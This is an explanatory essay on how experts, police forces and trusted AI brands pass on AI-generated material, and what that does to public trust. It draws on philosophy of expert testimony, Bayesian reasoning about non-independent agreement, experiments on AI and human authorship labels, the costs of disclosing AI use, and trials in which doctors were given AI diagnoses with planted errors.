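# When experts, officials and trusted AI brands pass on AI-generated material

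## Why people trust experts, and what changes when AI supplied the words

Most of what people know about medicine, crime or the climate comes from doctors, police forces, ministries and scientists, and they believe it largely because of who told them. Generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request, now supplies some of the words that these people and bodies issue under their own names. In October 2025, West Midlands Police, whose area includes Birmingham, England, gave a local safety committee a written report that mentioned an earlier football match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that had never taken place. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, wrote that one interviewee had traced the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

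To relay material is to pass it on under one's own name or office without having produced it. The person or body that does this is the relayer, here the police force. A credential is a title, office or affiliation that signals to an audience that the speaker is competent. Source credibility is how far an audience believes a message because of its apparent sender. A hallucination is false content that an AI model produces as if it were fact, as happened with the match. Provenance is the record of where content came from and how it changed on the way. A full record for the match would have shown the committee that it came from an AI search, when they might have expected a fixture list.

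### Why an expert's word counts as evidence

A hearer who cannot check a claim can still learn something about the person who makes it. Alvin Goldman (2001) gives two examples in *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how laypeople can judge specialists. In the first, a passer-by states a difficult mathematical proposition, and whether the hearer should accept it depends partly on whether the passer-by is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. In the second, a driver rests in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the traffic. The driver has reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded.

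Philosophers disagree about how much a hearer must know before trusting a speaker. John Hardwig held that laypeople rely on experts blindly. Tyler Burge held that people may accept what others present as true unless they have stronger reasons against it. On either view, Goldman's blindfold removes whatever entitlement the driver had to accept what was said.

People who don't know an expert personally have to rely on her credentials. Goldman treats degrees and professional licences as verdicts by other experts that the holder has mastered the methods of the field and knows its basic facts. A credential is therefore evidence of what its holder can do, but not of what she did on a particular occasion. The audience assumes, usually correctly, that the doctor looked at the scan before describing it. When an expert relays AI output without examining it, that assumption is false, and her credentials,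 though genuine, no longer support the claim.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), a paper on how AI systems should treat their sources, separates verification from testimony. In verification, the audience can inspect the grounds for itself, as with a proof or an experiment with open methods, so the speaker's identity adds nothing that inspection can't provide. A reader who can follow a proof loses nothing if a machine wrote it. With testimony, such as a diagnosis or a police assessment, the audience has little besides the speaker to go on, so it matters a great deal whether the speaker checked the claim.

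### The doctor who passes on a diagnosis

Experts relayed other people's conclusions long before AI, and philosophers have argued about when they may do so. One common view is that anyone who knows something is well placed to assert it. Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher who works on testimony, published a counterexample in 2011. In it, Matilda is an oncologist with fifteen years of experience, and her patient Derek has severe abdominal pain. His scans arrive on her day off, so Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them. Just before Derek's appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that he has pancreatic cancer, without details or reasons. Matilda gives Derek the diagnosis, which is correct.

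Lackey calls Matilda's knowledge of the diagnosis isolated second-hand knowledge. It is second-hand because it rests wholly on Nancy's word, and isolated because Matilda knows nothing else relevant. Lackey concludes that Matilda should not flatly assert the diagnosis. As Derek's oncologist, Matilda has duties that a neighbour or receptionist would not have, chiefly to be able to explain, at least in part, why the diagnosis is right.

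Bird and Hills (2024) give the most detailed reply in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, arguing that Matilda does nothing wrong as far as knowledge goes. They point out that Lackey's rule oddly lets Matilda tell Derek that Nancy knows he has cancer, and that whatever Nancy knows is true, but forbids her to tell him that he has cancer.

Their main argument is that science could not function under Lackey's rule. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, briefed the public on COVID-19 with figures that came mostly from other people's analyses. A physicist who leads a large project announces her teams' results without rechecking them, and her own check would probably be less reliable than their work. On this account, expertise includes knowing whose work to trust.

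Bird and Hills also explain why many readers share Lackey's discomfort. In another of her cases, a negligent NASA manager tells a congressional hearing what destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, relying only on a co-worker's word. The committee had invited him as an expert on that question and reasonably expected him to use his expertise. His credentials show that his technical judgement is reliable, but not that he is a good judge of informants. So the committee may learn the truth from him without being able to tell that it has.

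This dispute has limited bearing on AI, because both sides assume that the informant is reliable. Nancy is competent, and Matilda knows the diagnosis. Bird and Hills defend experts who pass on what they know. Their defence does not cover someone who relays a chatbot's answer without good grounds for thinking it reliable, because she does not know the answer, even if it happens to be true.

It can cover some machines. In one of their examples, a laboratory analyses blood samples, increasingly with an automated system, and sends a specialist only the result when the case is straightforward. When the data are hard to interpret, it sends her the data as well. She is justified in announcing the result alone because the method has a very high success rate on easy cases, and the hard ones reach a person who can judge them. A general chatbot that answers every question in the same assured tone does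 not separate easy cases from hard ones in this way.

Nancy can also answer for her diagnosis, which a chatbot cannot do. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from written human testimony, but no speaker takes responsibility for what they produce. The paper also predicts that training will preserve the general features of a practice more consistently than the identity of sources. If so, a model can write something that reads like a specialist's letter without having retained where the letter's claims came from.

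*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI answers reach readers in finished form, without visible traces of doubt, conflict or evidence, and that plausible wording takes the place of evaluation. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) rejects the comparison between human and machine behind that argument but accepts its warning. Both papers make conceptual arguments and measure nothing, but they do identify a way in which AI-generated material differs from an ordinary relay. Nancy's hurried sentence gave Matilda an obvious reason to ask for the scans, while a fluent page with references gives a busy reader much less reason to ask for the evidence.

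### Experts who echo one another

Audiences often look for a second opinion, and agreement among experts normally reassures them. Goldman asks when that agreement should reassure them. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers give an outsider no more reason to believe the guru than his word alone, just as a rumour becomes no more credible when a fourth person repeats it.

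Goldman proves the point with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Let H be the claim, X the event that one expert believes it and Y the event that another expert does. The first expert's belief contributes the ratio P(X | H) / P(X | not H), where the bar means "given". The other expert's agreement then multiplies the odds by

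P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

A blind follower is certain to agree with X whether H is true or false, so both probabilities are 1, their ratio is 1, and the follower's agreement does not change the odds of H. Someone who copies X only 80% or 40% of the time also adds nothing if the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A second expert adds weight only if she is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. She might reach her view independently, for example by running her own experiment, or she might go through X's reasons, look for objections that X missed and find that they fail.

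David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* (2007) that the principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Lackey criticised it in 2013 using a distinction that is directly relevant to relaying. Zach Barnett explains the distinction in *Belief Dependence* with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad double-checked the answer, his agreement counts. If he only judged that Beth was good at logic, his copying is still some evidence that she is reliable.

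Barnett grants this and defends a refined version of the rule against double counting. If an outsider could have predicted with certainty that two people would agree, their shared opinion counts as one. He describes a person who tells the sex of chicks by one method while millions of people use another. Each method is right 90% of the time, and everyone applies their method correctly. If the two methods disagree about a particular chick, an onlooker should consider each answer about equally likely, because the millions of matching answers count as a single use of one method.

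Professionals who put the same question to the same AI model resemble Barnett's millions to the extent that the model gives them the same answer, even if each acted alone and in good faith. Jack Wright (2024) adds in *The Value of Independence between Experts* that deciding separately is not enough, because ten identical experts who work apart have in effect checked the same evidence ten times. A group's agreement is stronger evidence when its members bring different knowledge to the question, but members who share a chatbot's answer add that knowledge only if they use it to test the answer.

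Goldman's formula covers Lackey's observation. Someone's decision to pass on a claim is evidence for it to the extent that they would have held it back if it were false.

### A worked example

The figures here are hypothetical. Suppose a reader has no idea whether a claim is true, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that experts who check are right 95% of the time and that unchecked AI output on the same kind of question is right 70% of the time, with errors equally likely in either direction.

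When an expert who checked a claim asserts it, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The odds become 19 to 1, which is a probability of 95%. When the expert relays unchecked output, the ratio is 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.33, and the probability is 70%. A reader who wrongly assumes the expert checked will therefore be 95% confident in a claim that is only 70% likely to be true, and will expect one such claim in twenty to be false when six in twenty are.

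If a second expert relays the same output, the reader takes the two relays for separate checks and multiplies the odds by 19 again, reaching 361 to 1, or 99.7%. By Goldman's argument, the second relay leaves the true odds unchanged, so the claim still deserves 70% confidence. Even if the experts had relayed different unchecked outputs with independent errors, the claim would deserve only 84%.

| What the experts did | What the reader believes | What the claim deserves |
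|---|---|---|
| One expert relayed unchecked output | 95% | 70% |
| Two experts relayed the same unchecked output | 99.7% | 70% |
| Two experts relayed separate unchecked outputs with independent errors | 99.7% | 84% |

The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how much the relayer's judgement helps. Suppose an expert passes on everything that is right and, just from reading it, stops 60% of what is wrong. Out of 100 outputs she passes on 70 true ones and 12 false ones, so a relayed claim has about an 85% chance of being true. That is a real improvement on 70%, and Lackey is right to insist on it. To reach the 95% that the reader assumes, the expert would have to stop about 88% of the errors, which is hard to do by reading alone when the errors are fluent and plausible.

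Honest experts also lose trust when others pass on unchecked AI output. Suppose one expert statement in five is unchecked AI output, and expert statements overall are right 90% of the time. If readers cannot tell which statements are unchecked, they have to trust the careful experts less than those experts deserve. Disclosing that AI was used would let readers discount only the statements that deserve it.

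### Three routes to misplaced trust

Some people who pass on AI-generated material hide its origin and let their audience believe, because their name is on it, that they did work they did not do. They could correct this at any time by checking the material or disclosing where it came from.

In other cases, the relayer does not know that AI was used. Large organisations pass drafts upward, and the person who signs may be several steps away from the person who typed the query. The chief constable of West Midlands Police told members of Parliament that his force had not used AI. The Spectator reported that he later said he had thought the match came from a Google search. A relayer in this position cannot disclose the use of AI and, if asked, will sincerely give a wrong answer. Only a record of how the draft was produced, passed along with it, would help.

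On the remaining route, people rely on the AI's brand, with no human expert vouching for the words. Goldman distinguishes actual experts from reputational experts, whom many people believe to be experts whether or not they are. A well-known AI product can have that kind of reputation. Its users already know that a machine is answering, so they learn nothing new from disclosure. But they have no way to tell whether the successes that built its reputation were on questions like theirs.

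## Experiments that put different names on the same text

Psychologists measure source credibility by giving people the same text under different names and comparing their reactions. At Yale in 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on topics such as whether an atomic submarine was feasible. They attributed each article either to a source the students trusted, such as the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, or to one they distrusted, such as the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Students changed their opinions much more often when the article carried a trusted name, although they learned the facts equally well either way.

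Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. Hovland called the rise the sleeper effect, in which people remember a message but stop connecting it with its source. When Hovland and Herbert Kelman reminded listeners in a 1953 experiment who had spoken, the difference returned. Later researchers found the sleeper effect only under fairly narrow conditions. Where it occurs, it weakens corrections, because readers can remember a claim long after forgetting that its source was unreliable.

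### A scientist and a guru

In *The Einstein effect*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) used meaningless text, so that only the source could make it credible. They showed 10,195 people in 24 countries two three-sentence statements from a website that strings New Age buzzwords into grammatical sentences. One statement appeared with a photograph of a man in an old-fashioned suit in front of a chalkboard covered in equations, introduced as a scientific authority in particle physics. The other appeared with a man in robes against a purple galaxy, introduced as a spiritual authority in world religions. Both men had fictitious names. The researchers varied which text went with which man and which man came first, and participants rated each statement's credibility from 1 to 7.

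The scientist's nonsense scored 0.70 points higher than the guru's, with a 95% credible interval (the range that very probably contains the true value) of 0.60 to 0.79. It scored higher in all 24 countries. Before collecting data, the team had publicly registered a prediction of no overall difference, expecting the least religious participants to favour the scientist and highly religious ones to favour the guru. The gap shrank by 0.21 points for each standard deviation increase in religiosity, but participants one standard deviation more religious than average still favoured the scientist by about half a point.

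People who see both statements might guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. Hoogeveen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the first statement each participant saw, and the gap grew to 0.83. They also found that in an existing survey of 117,191 people, respondents in 140 of 143 countries on average trusted scientists more than traditional healers.

The median rating was the midpoint of the scale, which many participants probably chose because they could not tell whether the statement made sense. The gap of 0.70 therefore does not mean that most participants believed the nonsense. Of the ratings for the scientist, 76% were at the midpoint or above, against 55% for the guru. Like Goldman's hearer with the mathematics professor, participants had some reason to rely on the speaker's profession, and being wrong had no consequences for them.

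The main limitation is that no group read the statements without a named source, so the gap could come from trust in the scientist, distrust of the guru or both. Ratings of the guru varied more between people and countries than ratings of the scientist did. The paper cites another study in which nonsense seemed more profound when attributed to names such as Aristotle or the Dalai Lama than when it had no author, so a name can add credibility as well as remove it. The photograph, background and profession changed together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. Participants were students in some countries and members of paid online panels in others, which makes comparisons between countries unreliable.

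Software had generated the scientist's statement without the participants knowing. The website was far simpler than a modern chatbot, but as in a relay, machine-made words appeared under an expert's name.

### Identical medical advice from a doctor or a chatbot

Experiments on AI labels show readers the same text but tell some of them that a machine wrote it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people four short exchanges from a digital health platform, in which patients asked about quitting smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux and received an answer. A label said the answer came from a physician, an AI chatbot or the two together.

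The first study had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities, and the second had 1,230 who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. In both, readers found the "physician" answers more reliable and more empathetic than the "AI" answers, but no easier to understand. In the first study, the gap in reliability was a Cohen's *d* of 0.28, meaning the difference between the two group averages was 0.28 times the typical spread of individual answers. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader from the physician group would rate the advice higher than a random reader from the AI group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the second study, people were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI was involved.

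The second study labelled some answers as a chatbot's, revised and supplemented by a licensed doctor. Readers trusted these no more than answers labelled as the chatbot's alone.

ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted every answer, and a physician had edited the drafts, added information and checked them for accuracy. The joint label was therefore true, but it earned less trust than the false label crediting a physician alone. A doctor who did the same work would have earned more trust by signing the answers without mentioning ChatGPT.

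Reis and colleagues describe the result as a bias against AI. Trusting these particular answers less was a mistake, since a physician had checked them. But it may be reasonable to trust AI-labelled advice less in general, because a reader who sees only the label has to go by how reliable such advice usually is. The study has no unlabelled group, so it cannot show whether the AI label lowered trust or the physician label raised it. Participants also judged answers to other people's questions. When they could save a link to the supposed platform, 19.3% of the physician group, 18.5% of the AI group and 22.9% of the joint group did so, and the differences were not statistically significant.

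### Doctors who say that they use AI

The same three researchers then applied the label to the doctor instead of the advice. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025) showed 1,276 US adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors. One group saw an advertisement that did not mention AI, while the other groups saw the same advertisement with a statement that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

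| What the advertisement said about AI | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Used for administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Used for diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| Used for treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Mentioning any of the three uses of AI lowered every rating, even when the doctor used it only for paperwork, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the uses. The effects were small (Cohen's *d* between 0.16 and 0.41) and largest for willingness to book an appointment.

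The group in this study that read nothing about AI is a good stand-in for the patients of a doctor who uses AI and doesn't mention it, because those patients would see the same advertisement and give the same ratings. But the setting is artificial. An advertisement that mentions AI makes it part of the sales pitch, and patients might react differently if their own doctor brought it up during an appointment.

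How a doctor uses AI may matter more to patients than whether the doctor uses it. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies, of 489 and 570 people in Germany, in which participants imagined being the patient in four eye consultations. In some versions, an AI system highlighted features in images of the retina and the doctor interpreted them. In others, it also suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed. In the first study, trust in the decision averaged 5.37 out of 7 with highlighting alone and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly.

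The second study also varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. Compared with highlighting, a suggested diagnosis still lowered trust when she looked at the images and the output together, but not when she examined the images and formed a judgement first. In their written comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor. A doctor who followed it blindly would add no more than Goldman's non-discriminating reflector, while one who has already reached her own view can disagree with the AI.

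### A human label on a bad argument

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) included an unlabelled group, which the 2024 medical study lacked, and tested two kinds of shared authorship. They recruited 505 US adults online and assigned each to one of five conditions. Everyone received a short introduction to logical fallacies and then read 32 comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation or a slippery slope. Participants rated each comment's logical accuracy and, at the end, their trust in the commenter, both on 5-point scales. All of the comments came from an existing dataset and had been written by people with AI assistance.

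| Label on the comments | Rated logic of the flawed comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Trust was about the same with the AI label as with no label, but the human label raised it by 0.86 points. The human label also raised ratings of bad arguments by almost a point, while readers rated sound comments about the same under every label. People in the two conditions with a human in the lead spent about 25 minutes on the comments, compared with about 28 in the other conditions, which suggests that they checked less. When the researchers gave the same comments and labels to three language models, the models' ratings hardly changed with the label.

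The word order in the joint labels mattered a great deal. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean that a person had the ideas and AI polished them, and "AI with human assistance" to mean the reverse. This may explain why the doctor's involvement got no credit from readers in the 2024 medical study, where the joint label described a chatbot's text that a doctor had revised. In both experiments and in the eye consultations, readers gave credit to a human who contributed first and little or none to one who revised the text afterwards.

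Someone who passes on AI text can exploit this, since "I wrote this with some help from AI" is hard to check and can mean anything from a spelling correction to a complete draft. Nahar and colleagues warn that people could use signs of human involvement to make faulty arguments more persuasive. However, the commenters in their study were anonymous and had no credentials. Half of the comments were faulty, which is probably more than readers usually meet. Some participants misremembered their label, but the main results held when they were excluded.

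### Labels that changed nothing, and one that helped falsehoods

Labels change people's trust in a text more easily than their opinions, so disclosing that AI wrote a message may not make it much less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this in July 2024 with 1,601 Americans. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote messages in favour of four policies that few people had strong views about, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100, read one message, and rated it again. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author.

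The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more). Older participants were an exception, with support rising about three points less with the AI label than with the human one. The AI label made practically no difference compared with no label. The labels also did not change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Participants noticed the label and believed it, with 94.6% of the AI group thinking that AI was the author.

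The result does not rule out a modest effect of the AI label. The researchers designed the experiment to detect a difference of three points, and the interval extends almost to that size. At the lower end of the interval, the label would remove a little under a third of the message's effect.

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found that labelling posts as AI-generated can do harm. They showed 433 people in China eight popular science posts about food safety and disease prevention, in the style of the social media site Weibo. GPT-4 wrote all eight, four from accurate articles and four from rumours that experts had debunked. Some posts carried a red notice that the content had been detected as AI-generated. Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

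The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points and, based on the coefficients in the researchers' statistical model, raised that of false posts by about 0.71. Readers rated true posts about 0.8 points above false ones without the notice, but rated the two about the same with it. On food safety, even participants with more negative attitudes to AI found false posts more credible with the notice.

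Lin and Zhang suggest that readers think of machines as objective, which would help a false post that sounds factual, and also as cold, which would count against a good explanation. A simpler possibility is that the notice led people to judge the author and pay less attention to the content. The researchers had selected true posts that test readers found credible and false posts that test readers doubted, so paying less attention to the content would move both ratings towards the middle, raising those of false posts and lowering those of true ones. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It used only eight posts and a mostly young, university-educated sample, and Lin and Zhang think that more favourable attitudes to AI in China may have contributed to the results.

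### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement between experiments comes from their asking readers about different things. A reader can think less of an author and still accept what the author wrote. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment by Rae in which labels did not change trust in the quality of a text, but readers thought that people who had used AI were less qualified and had put in less effort. In another experiment, described in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), readers considered news articles with an AI label less trustworthy even though they judged them accurate and fair. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers judged writers more harshly as the disclosed share of AI writing rose, and one complained that a writer had made "barely any effort to proofread".

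Perceived effort matters less when readers care mainly about the result. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) put human and AI labels on short stories and found no reliable effect on how much readers enjoyed them or how creative they seemed. Readers did think that the stories labeled human had taken far longer to write.

The difference between judging the author and judging the text cannot explain all the results, because Gallegos and colleagues also asked about accuracy and found no effect. Their readers could evaluate the evidence and arguments in the messages, and the researchers had corrected factual errors. Headlines give readers much less to evaluate. In an experiment by Altay and Gilardi, also described in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, an AI label reduced the perceived accuracy of both true and false headlines. The researchers concluded that people took the label to mean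 that no human had supervised the work. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a larger test on a probability sample of UK adults, also found lower perceived accuracy, but limited effects beyond that.

This fits the distinction between verification and testimony. Readers could judge the policy messages themselves, but someone reading medical advice or a meaningless sentence about energy and consciousness has to rely on the source. The comments in *Label Over Logic?* fit the distinction less well, since a reader can in principle spot a fallacy without outside knowledge. But fallacies are hard to spot, and people seem to have taken the human label to mean that they didn't need to look for them.

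People's assumptions when there is no label also vary. In the policy experiment, 39% of the unlabelled group thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. Readers of anonymous online comments may be just as uncertain, which would explain why the human label added trust there while the AI label took none away. People looking at a doctor's advertisement already assume the doctor does her own work, so the statement about AI can only lower their opinion of her. Experts who relay AI output are in the same position, because their names work as a human label even if they don't say how they produced the text.

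*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans. Telling people that AI had written a profile lowered their trust in it only when they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 results from 76,142 people, found a small average aversion to AI among consumers (Cohen's *d* = −0.21). It concluded that this aversion depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. People can also react differently to a particular AI brand than to "AI" in general.

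### What a relayer gains by saying nothing

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on how admitting to AI use affects trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), the university's account of the work, reports that trust fell every time. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. The effect persisted among people familiar with AI and when the disclosure was worded more gently, for example by saying that a human had reviewed the output or that AI had only done the proofreading. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI.

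A relayer who cares only about trust therefore faces a gamble. Let D be the trust lost by disclosing, E the larger amount lost through exposure, and p the probability of exposure. Silence costs p × E on average, so it is the better bet whenever

p < D / E

Ober gives no figure for the penalty for being found out. If that penalty were a hypothetical 40% and the penalty for disclosure 20%, staying silent would have the lower expected penalty as long as the chance of being found out was below 50%. If the penalty for being found out were 25%, the threshold would rise to 80%. A doctor who uses a chatbot to draft a letter that only one patient will read has a much smaller chance of being found out than that.

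Someone who has checked the material thoroughly before passing it on faces the same gamble. She knows that the content is sound, but the experiments suggest that readers will trust her less if she discloses the AI and her review of it. Disclosure then reduces trust in careful and careless experts by about the same amount, and silence earns both the trust that belongs to checked work. As long as no error comes to light, an expert gains no trust by checking. The eye consultations are the most encouraging evidence on this point, because patients there did respond to a doctor who made her own judgment first, but they read a description of her conduct that real patients seldom receive.

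When some experts disclose their use of AI, readers may also give more credence to colleagues who don't. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* summarises research on the implied truth effect. When only some disputed items carry a warning, people find the items without one more credible, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. Applying this to AI disclosures is an extrapolation, because a warning about disputed content means something different from a note about AI.

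*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), however, reports a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which disclosure raised the trust of people reading research abstracts. Without a statement about AI, readers speculated about where the text had come from, and a disclosure settled their suspicions. They gave the highest clarity ratings to abstracts that humans had written and a language model had edited. If readers come to suspect AI everywhere, they will stop taking the lack of a disclosure as a sign that a human wrote the text, and the gain from not disclosing will shrink.

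People also leave their AI use undisclosed without weighing the consequences. The same paper cites a survey of 777 researchers, which suggests that some do this because they have decided for themselves that their use was appropriate, or because using AI has come to seem normal.

Disclosing AI use can help readers even when it hurts whoever discloses it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment in which news readers saw detailed statements about AI use, human oversight and accountability. They checked sources more often, as disclosure should encourage them to do, but they also trusted the outlet less and were less inclined to subscribe, although they had said they preferred detail. Making disclosure compulsory would make it riskier to stay silent, but it would not prevent the loss of trust, since trust fell in Schilke and Reimann's experiments whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

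### Following hidden AI text to a reader

Most of these experiments start with a finished text and a label that the researchers chose, so they do not observe a real person deciding what to pass on. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the whole process, including that decision.

Their main study began with 1,501 UK adults, who each wrote paragraphs giving their opinion on three political questions. For each question, an AI model wrote a paragraph on the person's behalf, working from a numerical rating of agreement, a few bullet points or the person's own paragraph. The writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own. Another group of writers was warned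 that AI tends to distort how readers see them, but they did not edit more.

Then 10,017 other people rated the paragraphs without any mention of AI. AI assistance had, in effect, given ordinary people some of the outward signs of expertise. On 100-point scales, raters found the AI-assisted versions 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, and their writers 7.8 points more confident. The odds that raters would place a writer in a higher education category were about five times as high for the AI-assisted versions.

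Two follow-up studies measured the effects on trust and persuasion. In one, 802 readers could send any part of 20 pence to the author of a paragraph, knowing that the author would receive three times the amount and could return some of it. They sent 1.56 pence more to AI-assisted authors. In the other, 7,996 readers gave their opinion on political questions before and after reading a paragraph, and AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale. Both gains were larger where AI had changed the impression of the writer most, and where it had changed the impression little, the gain in trust was small and the gain in persuasion disappeared.

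People who pass on AI text without saying so may therefore benefit twice, by keeping the credit for human work and by gaining trust from the AI's fluency. But the writers in this experiment were members of the public, and readers saw no names, titles or offices, so it did not test what a credential would add. The writers also wrote opinions, which have no factual errors for a reviewer to miss. To extend the design to experts, researchers would need to give professionals AI material with known mistakes, let them decide what to issue under their own names, and measure what readers believed. Röttger and colleagues expect that writers with more at stake might edit more carefully than their participants did.

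## Doctors given wrong AI advice

Medical researchers have given doctors flawed AI advice and scored their answers, which is the first half of the experiment that Röttger and colleagues' work leaves open. The trials measure how often experts miss an error, but not how an audience responds, because they end before any patient hears the diagnosis.

### A trial with planted errors

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors from medical institutions in Pakistan for a randomised trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the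 doctors got recommendations without errors, while the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the doctors' top diagnosis alone, the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

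Those averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases contained no error. If the two groups did equally well on those, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among doctors who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

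The trial was small, and most doctors would stop using an adviser that was wrong half the time. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. An earlier trial by the same research group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests that flawed advice may not have been worse. Doctors with similar training averaged 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources alone. The two trials had different participants and possibly different cases, so their scores are not strictly comparable.

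Other researchers have found similar losses. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the AI's output did not significantly reduce the loss.

### How a wrong answer gets past a doctor

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it among pilots and later among clinicians.

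A doctor working alone gathers findings and then looks for a diagnosis that explains them, whereas a doctor who already has a fluent answer starts from that diagnosis and looks for findings that fit it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, point out that testing a suggestion is a different mental task from reaching a diagnosis independently. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), describes research in which clinicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. This research supports the preference of the patients in the eye consultations, who trusted a doctor more if she examined the images first.

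The doctor then has to decide whether to check the AI's advice. Checking takes time and seems unnecessary if the AI has usually been right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. People therefore defer most on the questions where a reader most depends on the expert.

Some doctors check AI advice and are still misled. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians with CORA, an AI system that answers questions and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their original answer.

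In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. A typical misleading passage might cover the right disease or drug but lack the evidence that settled the question. The researchers had removed the names of the guidelines and textbooks, so physicians were persuaded without seeing a trusted title.

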